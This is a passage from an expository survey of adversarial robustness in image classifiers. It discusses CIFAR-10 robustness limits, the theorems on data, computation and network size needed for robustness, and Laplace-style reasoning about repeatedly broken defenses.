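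It wasn't. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found a set of digits that expanded to only 1.75%. They searched among half-spaces instead of boxes. If the boundary is w·x + b = 0 and the errors lie on the negative side, the ℓ∞ distance from a correctly classified picture x to the nearest error is

$$\frac{w\cdot x + b}{\|w\|_1}$$

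where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A good half-space therefore has a direction w along which pictures vary a lot compared with ‖w‖₁, so that few of them lie just outside the boundary. Prescott and colleagues tried the main directions of variation in the data and adjusted versions of them. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their best half-space held 5.22% of the pictures and expanded to 6.28%, which raised the estimate of intrinsic robustness from about 82% to 93.7%.

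They first tested their method on artificial data for which they could calculate the answer. Any set holding half of a 784-dimensional normal distribution must expand to at least 84.13% at a budget of one standard deviation. Their search found a set that expanded to 84.18%, while every set the 2019 method found expanded to 100%.

A search that misses good error sets makes the limit look too low, whereas a poor attack makes a network look too robust because it misses adversarial examples. Sampling error could still make the estimate of 93.7% too high, but Prescott and colleagues measured the expansion on about 30,000 pictures that they had not used to choose the half-space, so the uncertainty is a fraction of a percentage point.

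Photographs behave very differently from evenly spread points because their pixels are correlated. Suppose pixel values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. If the 3,072 values are independent, an error set holding 5% of pictures must expand to at least 64%. If all the values rise and fall together, pictures differ mainly in overall brightness, with a standard deviation of nearly 14 in that direction, and the error set that expands least reaches only 5.4%. Real pictures are close to the second case. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.49, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set of CIFAR-10 pictures that expanded from 5.14% to 5.83%.

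### Errors that no real classifier makes

The 93.7% estimate comes from a strange classifier that labels every possible picture correctly except those in the half-space, which it always gets wrong. For example, it might be wrong about only the darkest 5% of pictures. An attacker would then have to darken a picture past the cutoff, and few pictures are close enough for a 3% change in brightness to do that.

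Building this classifier requires the correct labels that a learning algorithm is supposed to discover. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that training a classifier with that error set may be much harder than finding the set, or even infeasible. The estimates therefore show that an ordinary error rate of 5% does not force robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to be low, but they don't show whether such a classifier can be learned.

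Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the calculation never uses the labels. Shuffling the labels of all the pictures would make the task impossible to learn but leave the estimate unchanged. Their example is two overlapping clusters of points, each mostly of one class. The error set that expands least lies at the end of one cluster farthest from the other class. The points there are the easiest to classify, whereas real classifiers make their mistakes near the border between the classes.

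To get a more realistic limit, Zhang and Evans used labels that many people had given to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. A picture's label uncertainty is 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label. If 70% choose "cat" and 25% choose "dog" for a picture officially labeled "cat", its uncertainty is 0.55. The average over all the test pictures is below 0.1, but it is between 0.17 and 0.23 for the pictures that leading robust networks get wrong. Zhang and Evans therefore considered only error sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

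| Search on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Ordinary error rate | Estimated intrinsic robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, boxes | 5.9% | 82% |
| Prescott and colleagues, half-spaces | 5.2% | 93.7% |
| Half-spaces, as run by Zhang and Evans | about 8% | about 90% |
| Zhang and Evans, uncertain labels only | about 8% | about 82% |

The best network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66% and a clean error rate of about 8%. Today's record of 73.71% closes nearly half of the gap to 82%. That limit is not firm, however, because the threshold of 0.17 describes the networks trained so far, and a future network could make different mistakes. The search was also greedy, placing one shape at a time, and may have missed better sets. Still, the result suggests that ambiguous pictures account for more of the remaining failures than concentration of measure does, which fits Bartoldson and colleagues'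 finding that some altered pictures no longer match their labels.

Refusing to classify the most ambiguous pictures helps only a little. When Zhang and Evans let one robust network skip the 2% of test pictures with the most uncertain labels, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Skipping 2% could have raised it to 60.7% at most, if the network had got every skipped picture wrong under attack.

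### Larger pictures are not harder to defend

People often blame adversarial vulnerability on high dimension itself, because networks for large photographs are easier to fool than networks for small handwritten digits. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with a thought experiment in which each pixel of a 28-by-28-pixel digit is replaced with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, the picture has 3,136 dimensions instead of 784 but contains the same information.

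They proved that if each pixel is copied into a b × b block, the limit on robustness stays the same when the ℓ2 budget grows by a factor of b. A change to one pixel of the small picture becomes b² identical changes in the large one, so any attack on the small picture has a counterpart with b times the ℓ2 size. In the other direction, a classifier for large pictures can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for small ones. Averaging shrinks any change by at least a factor of b, so the classifier for large pictures is at least as robust under the larger budget. The picture's own ℓ2 size also grows by a factor of b, so the budget stays the same relative to the picture.

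Ordinary networks did get easier to fool as the digit images got larger. The theorem rules out a lower limit as the reason, so the cause must be training. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, and the size of the perturbation needed to fool them doubled each time the image width doubled.

Dimension alone doesn't explain why CIFAR-10 is harder than digits. Enlarged digits with 3,136 dimensions and CIFAR-10 pictures with 3,072 both come in ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a lower limit on achievable robustness for CIFAR-10, because its pictures vary more and fill more of the cube of possible images. The comparison can't establish that, because it only measures particular networks. Adversarially trained networks were not near the limit on CIFAR-10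 at 8/255, since later ones raised robust accuracy from 44% to almost 74%.

### How tightly packed and how far apart the classes are

If dimension isn't decisive, how the classes occupy the space must be. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* contains two theorems on this, one of which shows that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small volume. The proof uses the fact that a correctly classified picture is safe only if it lies at least ε from the edge of its class's region, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its edge. For example, cutting 1% off the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. So if most cat pictures are safe, most of them must lie in a tiny fraction of the cat region's volume.

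Since small volume isn't sufficient, the other theorem adds a condition on separation. Suppose each class has all but a share δ of its probability in its own set, and at most a share γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier fails on at most a share δ + γ of pictures under attack. It labels everything within ε of the cats' set "cat" and everything within ε of the dogs' set "dog". The condition uses 2ε so that these two margins don't overlap.

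Both theorems address whether the classifier exists and give no general method for finding it. But they turn the question into one about properties of the data, which people can partly measure.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each picture to the nearest training picture of a different class. For CIFAR-10, the smallest such ℓ∞ distance was 0.212 for training pictures and 0.220 for test pictures. The standard perturbation budget is 0.031, so a separation of 0.062 would be enough. They also found enough separation in three other datasets, after setting aside a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

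They also proved that a robust classifier exists when the classes are well separated. If every two classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can give each input the label of the closest class. An attacker who changes a cat picture by less than r leaves it less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays "cat". For the CIFAR-10 training pictures, r is 0.106, more than three times the standard attack budget.

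This is weaker evidence than it appears. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 means only that some pixel value differs by 54 brightness levels, and almost any two photographs differ by that much somewhere, whatever they show. None of the roughly 1.1 billion pairs of CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels is closer than 0.212, so the classes would probably still look separated if someone assigned the labels at random, apart from near-duplicates. The measurement establishes only that a lookup table could classify the training pictures robustly.

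A useful classifier also has to label new pictures. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a picture can be closer to one from another class than to any from its own. For example, a new cat might be 0.25 from the nearest training dog and 0.30 from the nearest training cat, so a classifier that copies the label of the closest training picture would get it wrong even without an attack. Yang and colleagues concede that they measured only samples, and that their results do not imply perfect robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that if some pictures from different classes are closer together than the samples suggest, those pictures must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

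Bartoldson and colleagues judged some altered pictures invalid, such as the horse that had come to look like a dog. These pictures are not photographs from the dataset, so they don't change the measured separation. But they complicate the question further, because a classifier that still answered "horse" would count as robust while disagreeing with the people looking at the picture.

### The argument from human vision

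*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* also argues more directly that photographs cannot satisfy the theorems' assumptions. People recognize objects in photographs, and small changes to the images hardly affect their answers. A person is a classifier in the theorems' sense, so a robust classifier exists. People also make ordinary mistakes, such as confusing a badly written 5 with a 6, yet they seem robust. If they are, an error rate above zero does not necessarily make a classifier vulnerable on this kind of data.

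Nobody has properly tested human vision against adversarial attacks. The usual evidence that it is robust is that changes designed to fool a network don't fool a person. By the standards for testing defenses, this is a weak test, because it takes an attack designed for one model and tries it on a very different one. Attackers can't design changes for a person the same way, because they can't compute the gradient of a brain.

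Adversarial attacks on people have had some success. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes an experiment in which people saw altered pictures only briefly. Because the changes might simply have made the pictures harder to see, participants in one condition had to choose between two wrong labels. They chose the attacker's target more often, which a general loss of image quality would not explain.

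*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design small changes to pictures, which online participants sorted into nine categories. Changes designed with ordinary networks hardly affected their answers, but changes of the same ℓ2 size designed with robust networks disrupted them greatly. To produce the same disruption in people as in the network, the change typically had to be about twice as large. People's advantage is therefore real but modest, and an attack designed directly for people could only reduce it.

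How much this matters depends on the definition of a successful attack. People are vulnerable to at least some small changes under the label-change definition. Under the error-region definition, they are almost guaranteed to be robust, because what people see in a picture determines its correct label, so the argument is circular.

People are still much more robust than ordinary networks to the changes tried so far. The differences between them are systematic, and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that earlier studies found these differences with both limited and unlimited viewing time.

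### Networks that label noise with confidence

If the photographs don't make failure inevitable, networks probably fail because of what they learn in training. Salvatore and colleagues call the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class its perceptual manifold for that class. They sampled the manifold for "cat" by starting from random noise and following the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until that probability passed 90%. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting pictures varied in.

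One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along their main directions:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This measure equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. It gave the figure of about 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for the real photographs of a class. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors, which become more alike as the dimension rises. It gave about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network, which is only a lower bound because a reliable estimate would need far more samples.

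Larger models had the same problem. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, takes pictures with 150,528 dimensions. The set of pictures it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio of over 135,000, while real bedroom photographs had about 20. The set for a string of random letters was just as large.

A simplified model shows why this would make a network easy to fool. Suppose the set is flat, extends in d of the D dimensions, and is wide enough in those d that a random point differs from the nearest point in the set only in the other D − d. The average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the expected squared distance from the point to the set is about (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, that is 510 for d = 10 but only 2 for d = 3,060. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can cover a squared distance of about 3, which is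 enough to reach the set when d = 3,060 but far too little when d = 10.

Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional sets that lie farther from random points. Both predictions held in tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks. Almost all the sampled pictures looked like noise, but a few of the lowest-dimensional sets contained recognizable animals. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy had recognizable samples for deer, dog and horse, from sets with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

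The two confirmed predictions are not independent, because a short distance automatically produces a high dimension. Sampling starts from noise, which varies in every dimension. If a network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise and their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. It is still striking that an ordinary network's "cat" set comes close to nearly every noise picture. When the search started from photographs instead, the distances were slightly shorter.

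Dimension is also a poor explanation for the remaining failures. In the simplified model, a set with 250 dimensions has an expected squared distance of 470, far more than the standard budget allows, yet attacks still fool the most robust networks on more than a quarter of test pictures. One reason may be that an attacker only has to change the label, not reach 90% confidence in the new one. Another is that photographs are not random points. Another network in the study had 43.21% robust accuracy even though its "frog" set had a participation ratio of 3,016, so robustness can rise a lot while a set stays almost full-dimensional.

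The comparison with people is also uneven, because it compares every image a network accepts as a cat with only photographs of cats. People also recognize cats in drawings and noisy pictures, so the set they accept must be larger than the set of photographs. The study left out networks that mask their gradients, and sampling failed for two combinations of network and class, one of which involved the 2024 record holder.

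Most importantly, the evidence is a correlation. Adversarial training could make networks robust and also shrink these sets as a side effect. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension, so the study could not test whether reducing it directly would make a network robust.

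## Theorems about the cost of robustness

A proof that a robust classifier exists does not provide a way to find it. Building Yang and colleagues' closest-class classifier, for example, requires knowing every picture that each class could contain. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data are sufficient but the computation is infeasible, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The inevitability theorems address only whether a robust classifier exists. Other theorems show that robustness can require more training examples, more computation or a larger network, or can reduce clean accuracy.

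*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that many networks with random weights have adversarial examples before any training. Their design alone therefore does not make them robust, and training has to remove the adversarial examples.

### One example or a dozen

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a classification task simple enough that they could calculate how many training examples it needs. Each input consists of d numbers. Inputs from one class are scattered around a point θ, and inputs from the other around −θ. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, but the noise in each coordinate has a much larger standard deviation σ, which grows like the fourth root of d. A single coordinate therefore gives almost no information about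 the class.

One labeled example is still enough for ordinary learning. The learner uses an example x from the first class as its weights w, multiplies each number in a new input by the matching weight, and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, it assigns the input to the first class. With d = 3,072 and σ = 4.5, the sum for a new input from that class averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 1,180, so the answer is right over 99% of the time.

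An attacker who can change every coordinate by ε can lower this sum by ε times the total size of the weights, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on linear models. The weights come from one noisy example, so their average size is about 3.7 instead of 1. With ε = 0.5, the attacker lowers the sum by about 5,650, and accuracy falls to roughly 1%.

Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. With 12 examples, the average weight is about 1.3, the same attack lowers the sum by only about 2,040, and the classifier is right over 99% of the time even under attack. In general, the noise in the weights stops helping the attacker once εσ/√n is well below 1. Since σ² grows like √d, the number of examples needed grows as

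$$n \propto \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Ordinary learning needs little data here because errors in individual weights mostly cancel. The attacker chooses the direction of each change to the input so that these errors add up.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method does much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, expected accuracy under attack is no better than about 50%, the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same answer. In the proof, the learner's best estimate of θ is a point z whose coordinates are all smaller than ε, because the noise hides most of θ. The attacker subtracts z from inputs of the first class and adds it to inputs of the second. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training examples, so the same attack works against every classifier trained on those examples.

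The result shows that a robust classifier requires more examples but is still possible with enough of them. The increase is moderate, because a hundred times as many dimensions require only about ten times as many examples.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate back to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is then enough. Rounding removes the attacker's change here, whereas in many broken defenses it only hid the gradient. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar step to networks greatly reduced the number of training images they needed for robustness. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

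Robustness also takes more data in practice. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, clean accuracy leveled off with far fewer training pictures than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all its training pictures but on only 47% of the test pictures. Later networks set robustness records by training on extra photographs and synthetic pictures, which is further evidence that a shortage of data was part of the problem.

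### When robustness needs no extra data

Bubeck and colleagues showed that, for a large class of tasks, learning a robust classifier takes relatively few examples if one exists. Suppose a learner has a list of candidates, one of them perfectly robust. A candidate that fails under attack on at least 5% of inputs has a chance of about 10⁻¹¹¹⁴ of passing a check on 50,000 random examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Even if the list contained 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such candidates, the check would almost certainly eliminate them all. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the learner may have to examine every candidate, which is infeasible for a list this long.

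Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved a more general guarantee for tasks with two labels. If a family of classifiers contains a perfectly robust one, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. This is also how the number grows in ordinary learning. The guarantee holds for every kind of permitted change. The best earlier bound could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

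The new guarantee doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues' result. It covers the hardest data for a given family of classifiers, and for linear classifiers in d dimensions, learning from the hardest data takes about d examples even without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues chose data for which ordinary learning needs exceptionally few examples.

A single run of robust training, an idealized form of adversarial training, can fail no matter how many examples it gets, even for a family with a VC dimension of 1. The method in both papers runs it on many random subsets of the examples and lets the resulting classifiers vote. An attacker may still be able to fool each classifier with some small change to a given input, but fooling the vote requires a single change that fools half of them.

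Voting reduces the amount of data a learner needs but requires more computation. Montasser proved that, for some families, a learner that relies on such training runs needs exponentially many of them, no matter how much data it has. For a family with a VC dimension of 20, that can mean about two million runs. These families are worst cases, and for linear classifiers the number of runs grows only in proportion to the dimension. But the theorem assumes that each run finds the best classifier in the family, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks.

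Accepting weaker robustness can also reduce the data needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes tasks in which a model can learn to resist all but a small share of the permitted changes with no more examples than ordinary learning takes. That would be a poor guarantee against an attacker, who searches for the changes the model does not resist.

### A robust classifier that nobody can find

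Bubeck and colleagues' main result is a classification task that is hard to learn robustly even with enough data. They start with normally distributed noise in d dimensions and pick a few secret directions. Along these directions, inputs of the two classes cluster around different, well-separated values. They choose the values so that, for both classes, the average, the variance and many higher moments match those of ordinary noise. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify the inputs robustly, but an algorithm that has to discover them finds almost nothing that distinguishes the classes.

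They then add one more number to each input, 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other. An ordinary classifier can get every input right by reading this number. An attacker with a budget above ρ can overwrite it, so a robust classifier has to use the secret directions.

The proof covers algorithms in the statistical query model. In each query, the algorithm chooses a function and receives that function's average over the data, with a small error. It can make as many queries as it likes but never sees individual examples. Most standard learning methods fit this description, including gradient descent, which follows an average gradient. Bubeck and colleagues proved that any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in some power of d to find a robust classifier, although about d examples contain enough information.

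An algorithm outside this model might succeed, but a second paper makes that less likely. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. A robust classifier for the task does exist, and it tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves.

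The researchers built both tasks to be hard, and Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether natural data is hard too. On their task, no efficient algorithm in the model can do even slightly better than chance under attack, whereas adversarial training with gradient descent does far better than chance on CIFAR-10's photographs. Much of the robust information in photographs is therefore accessible, though the rest could still be hard to extract.

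Computational hardness can also protect the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs equally artificial tasks in which adversarial examples exist for many inputs but an attacker with limited computing power rarely finds them.

### How large the network has to be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many weights a network needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the ℓ2 size of the change in the input that caused it. A small constant means that small changes to a picture cannot change the output much. For n examples in d dimensions and a network with p weights, they proved that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

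$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

This requires inputs with strong concentration of measure, weights of reasonable size, and some noise in the labels. The network must also fit the training labels closely enough to memorize some of that noise.

The proof bounds the chance that one function fits random labels, then counts the functions a network can represent. The function has Lipschitz constant L, and the data are n inputs in d dimensions, each of length about 1, with random labels of +1 and −1. Because of concentration of measure, the function's output is close to its average for nearly all inputs, so it can't often be near +1 and also often near −1. The chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Unless p is at least about nd/L², it is very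 unlikely that any of them with Lipschitz constant L fits all the labels.

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Fitting the labels takes about 50,000 weights, but fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant around 1, takes about 154 million. A network with 1.54 million weights would have a constant of at least about 10, so its output could change from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.2, a fifth of the length of an input.

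But d should perhaps be the effective dimension, the number of dimensions in which pictures actually vary. Salvatore and colleagues estimated it at 10 to 20 for a CIFAR-10 class. With d = 20, a smooth fit needs only a million weights. Bartoldson and colleagues' networks had between 6 million and 316 million weights. All of them exceeded the lower threshold and the largest exceeded the higher one, yet attacks still succeeded.

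The uncertainty is just as large for ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke guessed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values and arrived at 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ weights, more than any robustly trained ImageNet network then had. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which with 14 million pictures gives 560 million weights, within the range of networks at the time. They call this whole comparison highly speculative.

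The factor d depends on concentration of measure, which seems to be weak in CIFAR-10 pictures. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) did not assume concentration and proved a lower bound of about √(n/p) for any data in a bounded region. For the network with 1.54 million weights, this lowers the bound from 10 to about 0.2, which is too low to prevent robustness.

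Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, showed that the original bound holds under a weaker form of concentration, but only if the network is not too large for the amount of data. With 50,000 examples, Peter's condition allows fewer than 800,000 weights. For larger networks, Peter's guarantee is weaker, and this weakening is unavoidable for some data with the weaker concentration. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites another extension of the bound, which covers common classification losses. Peter also cites a July 2026 proof by Shmalo that nearly settles the original conjecture about two-layer networks.

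Larger networks are also more robust in practice, but the law gives a necessary size, not a sufficient one. Peter describes earlier work on a simple model, random features, that stays vulnerable at any size. Bubeck and Sellke's example of a smooth fit with about nd weights puts a small bump around each training picture and returns 0 far from all of them, so it is useless for new pictures. The law also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't memorize the noise in its labels. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training early for this reason and cite experiments in which that helped. The law's minimum of about 154 million weights is feasible in any case. The measured scaling of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is far more discouraging than this theorem, because it leads to an estimate of 10³⁰ operations to match people.

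### Whether robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no amount of data, computation or network size gives both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1, where η is about 3/√d.

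A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. Averaging the weak features gives over 99% accuracy because their noise cancels. But an attacker who may change each feature by 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from its value for the correct label to its value for the wrong one. For d = 3,072, η is about 0.054, so a change of 0.11 per feature is enough. This change hardly affects the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1.

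The conflict comes from the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with nearly perfect clean accuracy must follow the weak features on those inputs. The attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and shifts its weak features so that it looks exactly like an input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier follows the weak features again and gives the wrong label. Inputs with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as the others, so the theorem caps robust accuracy at 19δ for a classifier with a clean error rate of δ. With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and with 96% it is at most 76%. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy can reach 95% robust accuracy.

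The theorem rules out having both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this task, but it doesn't apply to tasks with a better strong feature. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and score 100% on both measures. Yang and colleagues argue that real images are closer to that case because their classes are well separated. They attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods, which leave a large gap between performance on training and test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two robust training methods and improved clean and robust accuracy on test images.

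Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They note that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, the best current networks may get some of their accuracy from weak features that people ignore, and robust training would stop networks from using them. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it on the full datasets.

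Nakkiran offers another explanation in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019). As *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) summarizes it, accuracy falls because the family of classifiers is too simple to contain one that is both accurate and robust. If so, a larger family could remove the conflict, though not in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

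In newer theoretical work, too, whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy depends on the data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in one model with normally distributed classes, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data. In a special case of the same model, it does not lower clean accuracy at all.

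On CIFAR-10, robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks, but successive record holders have mostly improved on both clean accuracy and robustness. We would expect this if better training could remove the conflict, but also if the trade-off were real and today's networks were still too far from the limit to be constrained by it.

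## What can be inferred from each kind of evidence

The three re-evaluations covered 32 published defenses and broke 30. How much we can infer about the problem from these failures depends on how many independent tests they amount to. For a theorem, we need to check whether the data it describes resemble photographs, because the proof can be correct even if they don't.

### Failed attempts as data

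The simplest rule for learning from repeated failure comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose every attempt has the same unknown chance p of succeeding, and all values of p from 0 to 1 seem equally likely at first. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each failure makes high values of p less plausible. Averaging p over the values that remain plausible gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds:

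$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

After 20 broken defenses, this is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

Laplace's rule assumes that the attempts are independent for any given p, but 20 defenses that all hide the gradient are closer to one attempt made 20 times. Statisticians correct for this using ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts. It is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if the attempts always succeed or fail together. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives, the share of successes among n correlated attempts has a variance of

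$$p(1-p)\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

For k independent attempts, the variance would be p(1 − p)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent attempts:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation ρ between the outcomes of different attempts is 0.5, 20 broken defenses provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. Laplace's rule then gives the next attempt a 26% chance of success, compared with 4.5% if all 20 were independent.

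| Broken defenses | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5% | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 10.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8.4% | 25.0% |

The last column hardly changes because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes this point about scientific trials in general. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred trials and a thousand trials are each equivalent to about ten independent ones. High correlations also occur among systems built by different organizations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models from seven families graded the same items, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. By the same formula, the average correlation between their errors would be about 0.44.

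All these percentages are illustrative. Nobody has measured ρ for defenses, and it can't be estimated from a list of failures alone, because outcomes that never vary have no measurable correlation. Estimating it requires knowing why the defenses failed. Putting an effective number into Laplace's rule is also a shortcut, and the 26% applies only to an attempt unlike the earlier ones. A defense that repeats their shared flaw has a much smaller chance of working.

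Laplace knew that the rule depends only on the count. After using it to calculate the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow, he added that anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons should be far more confident. Similarly, someone who knows why 20 defenses failed should rely on that knowledge more than on the number of failures.

### A low success rate is not an impossibility

The pessimistic estimate of 4.5% applies only to the next defense. Under Laplace's assumptions, the probability of 20 failures in a row is 1/21 and the probability of 120 is 1/121. After 20 failures, the chance that the next 100 attempts also fail is therefore 21/121, or 17%, leaving an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. A field in which each main conference receives 50 to 100 defense papers could therefore have a very low success rate per defense and still solve its problem fairly soon.

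The rule also can't show that no solution exists, because it assumes success is possible. To allow for permanent failure, suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that defenses of the usual kinds can succeed at some unknown rate, a 25% chance that no robust classifier exists, and a 25% chance that one exists but is beyond the usual methods. After 20 independent failures, the first probability falls to 4.5% and the other two rise to 47.7% each. If ρ is 0.5, the probabilities are 26%, 37% and 37%.

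The last two stay equally well supported however many defenses fail, so only another kind of evidence, such as a theorem or a measurement of the data, can favor one over the other.

The actual record also includes two defenses that survived. Laplace's rule for s successes in n attempts is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 3/34, or 9%, for two successes in 32. But "success" here means only that a defense did about as well as originally reported. One of the two survivors had a robust accuracy of about 15% at roughly half the standard budget. The 9% therefore estimates how often published claims hold up, not how often someone solves the problem.

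### Measuring effort instead of attempts

Counting attempts gives a month's work the same weight as a ten-year program. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt measured resources instead. He considers problems whose difficulty we can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. He assumes each problem has an unknown threshold D, where spending D units of resources solves the problem and spending less achieves nothing.

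Someone who knows nothing about the scale of D should use a prior that looks the same at every scale, which leads to a Pareto distribution. After z units without success, the chance that the next unit solves the problem is

$$\frac{\alpha}{z}$$

where α describes how quickly large difficulties become improbable. Laplace's rule is nearly the case α = 1, with attempts as the units, since 1/(n + 2) is close to 1/n when n is large.

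In this model, the chance of success per unit of effort keeps falling, but the chance that doubling total effort will bring success stays at 1 − 2^(−α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 29% for α = 0.5. A long history of failure is therefore a poor guide to what happens when effort suddenly increases. If α is 1 and total effort grows tenfold, the chance of success is 90%.

Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a broad class of problems that people have solved. This probably makes the estimate too optimistic, because the sample leaves out unsolved problems. The Pareto distribution also implies that the problem is certainly solvable, but Cotton-Barratt warns that some problems will turn out to be impossible.

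The essay's other prior spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. After z units without success, the chance for the next unit is

$$\frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/z)}$$

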